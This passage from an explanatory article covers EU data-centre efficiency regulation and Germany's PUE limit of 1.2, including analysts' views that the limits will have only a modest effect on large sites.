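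The label still wouldn't cover wasted computing. In *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026), Uptime Intelligence expected operators to accept the March version but regretted that it didn't address the efficiency of IT equipment. According to Linklaters, the Commission must review the rules by the end of 2028 and will consider adding indicators of IT performance, a combined sustainability score and some auditing of the data.

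### Have limits changed any buildings?

There is little evidence yet on the effects of legal PUE limits. Germany's 1.2 limit covers only sites that opened in July 2026 or later, and they have two years to reach it. The first limit for older sites starts in July 2027. Some German sites already meet future requirements, so the limits are achievable, but the register can't show how many of their owners were preparing for the law and how many just wanted lower electricity bills.

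Donnellan and colleagues at the Uptime Institute expect laws such as Germany's to lower PUE over time, but they don't expect a "strong or dramatic" effect. This may be because sites above 10 MW already average 1.21, according to EU figures, so a limit of 1.2 requires little more than normal practice from the builder of a large AI data centre. The limits should matter more for small and old sites, which the German government now wants to give more leeway.
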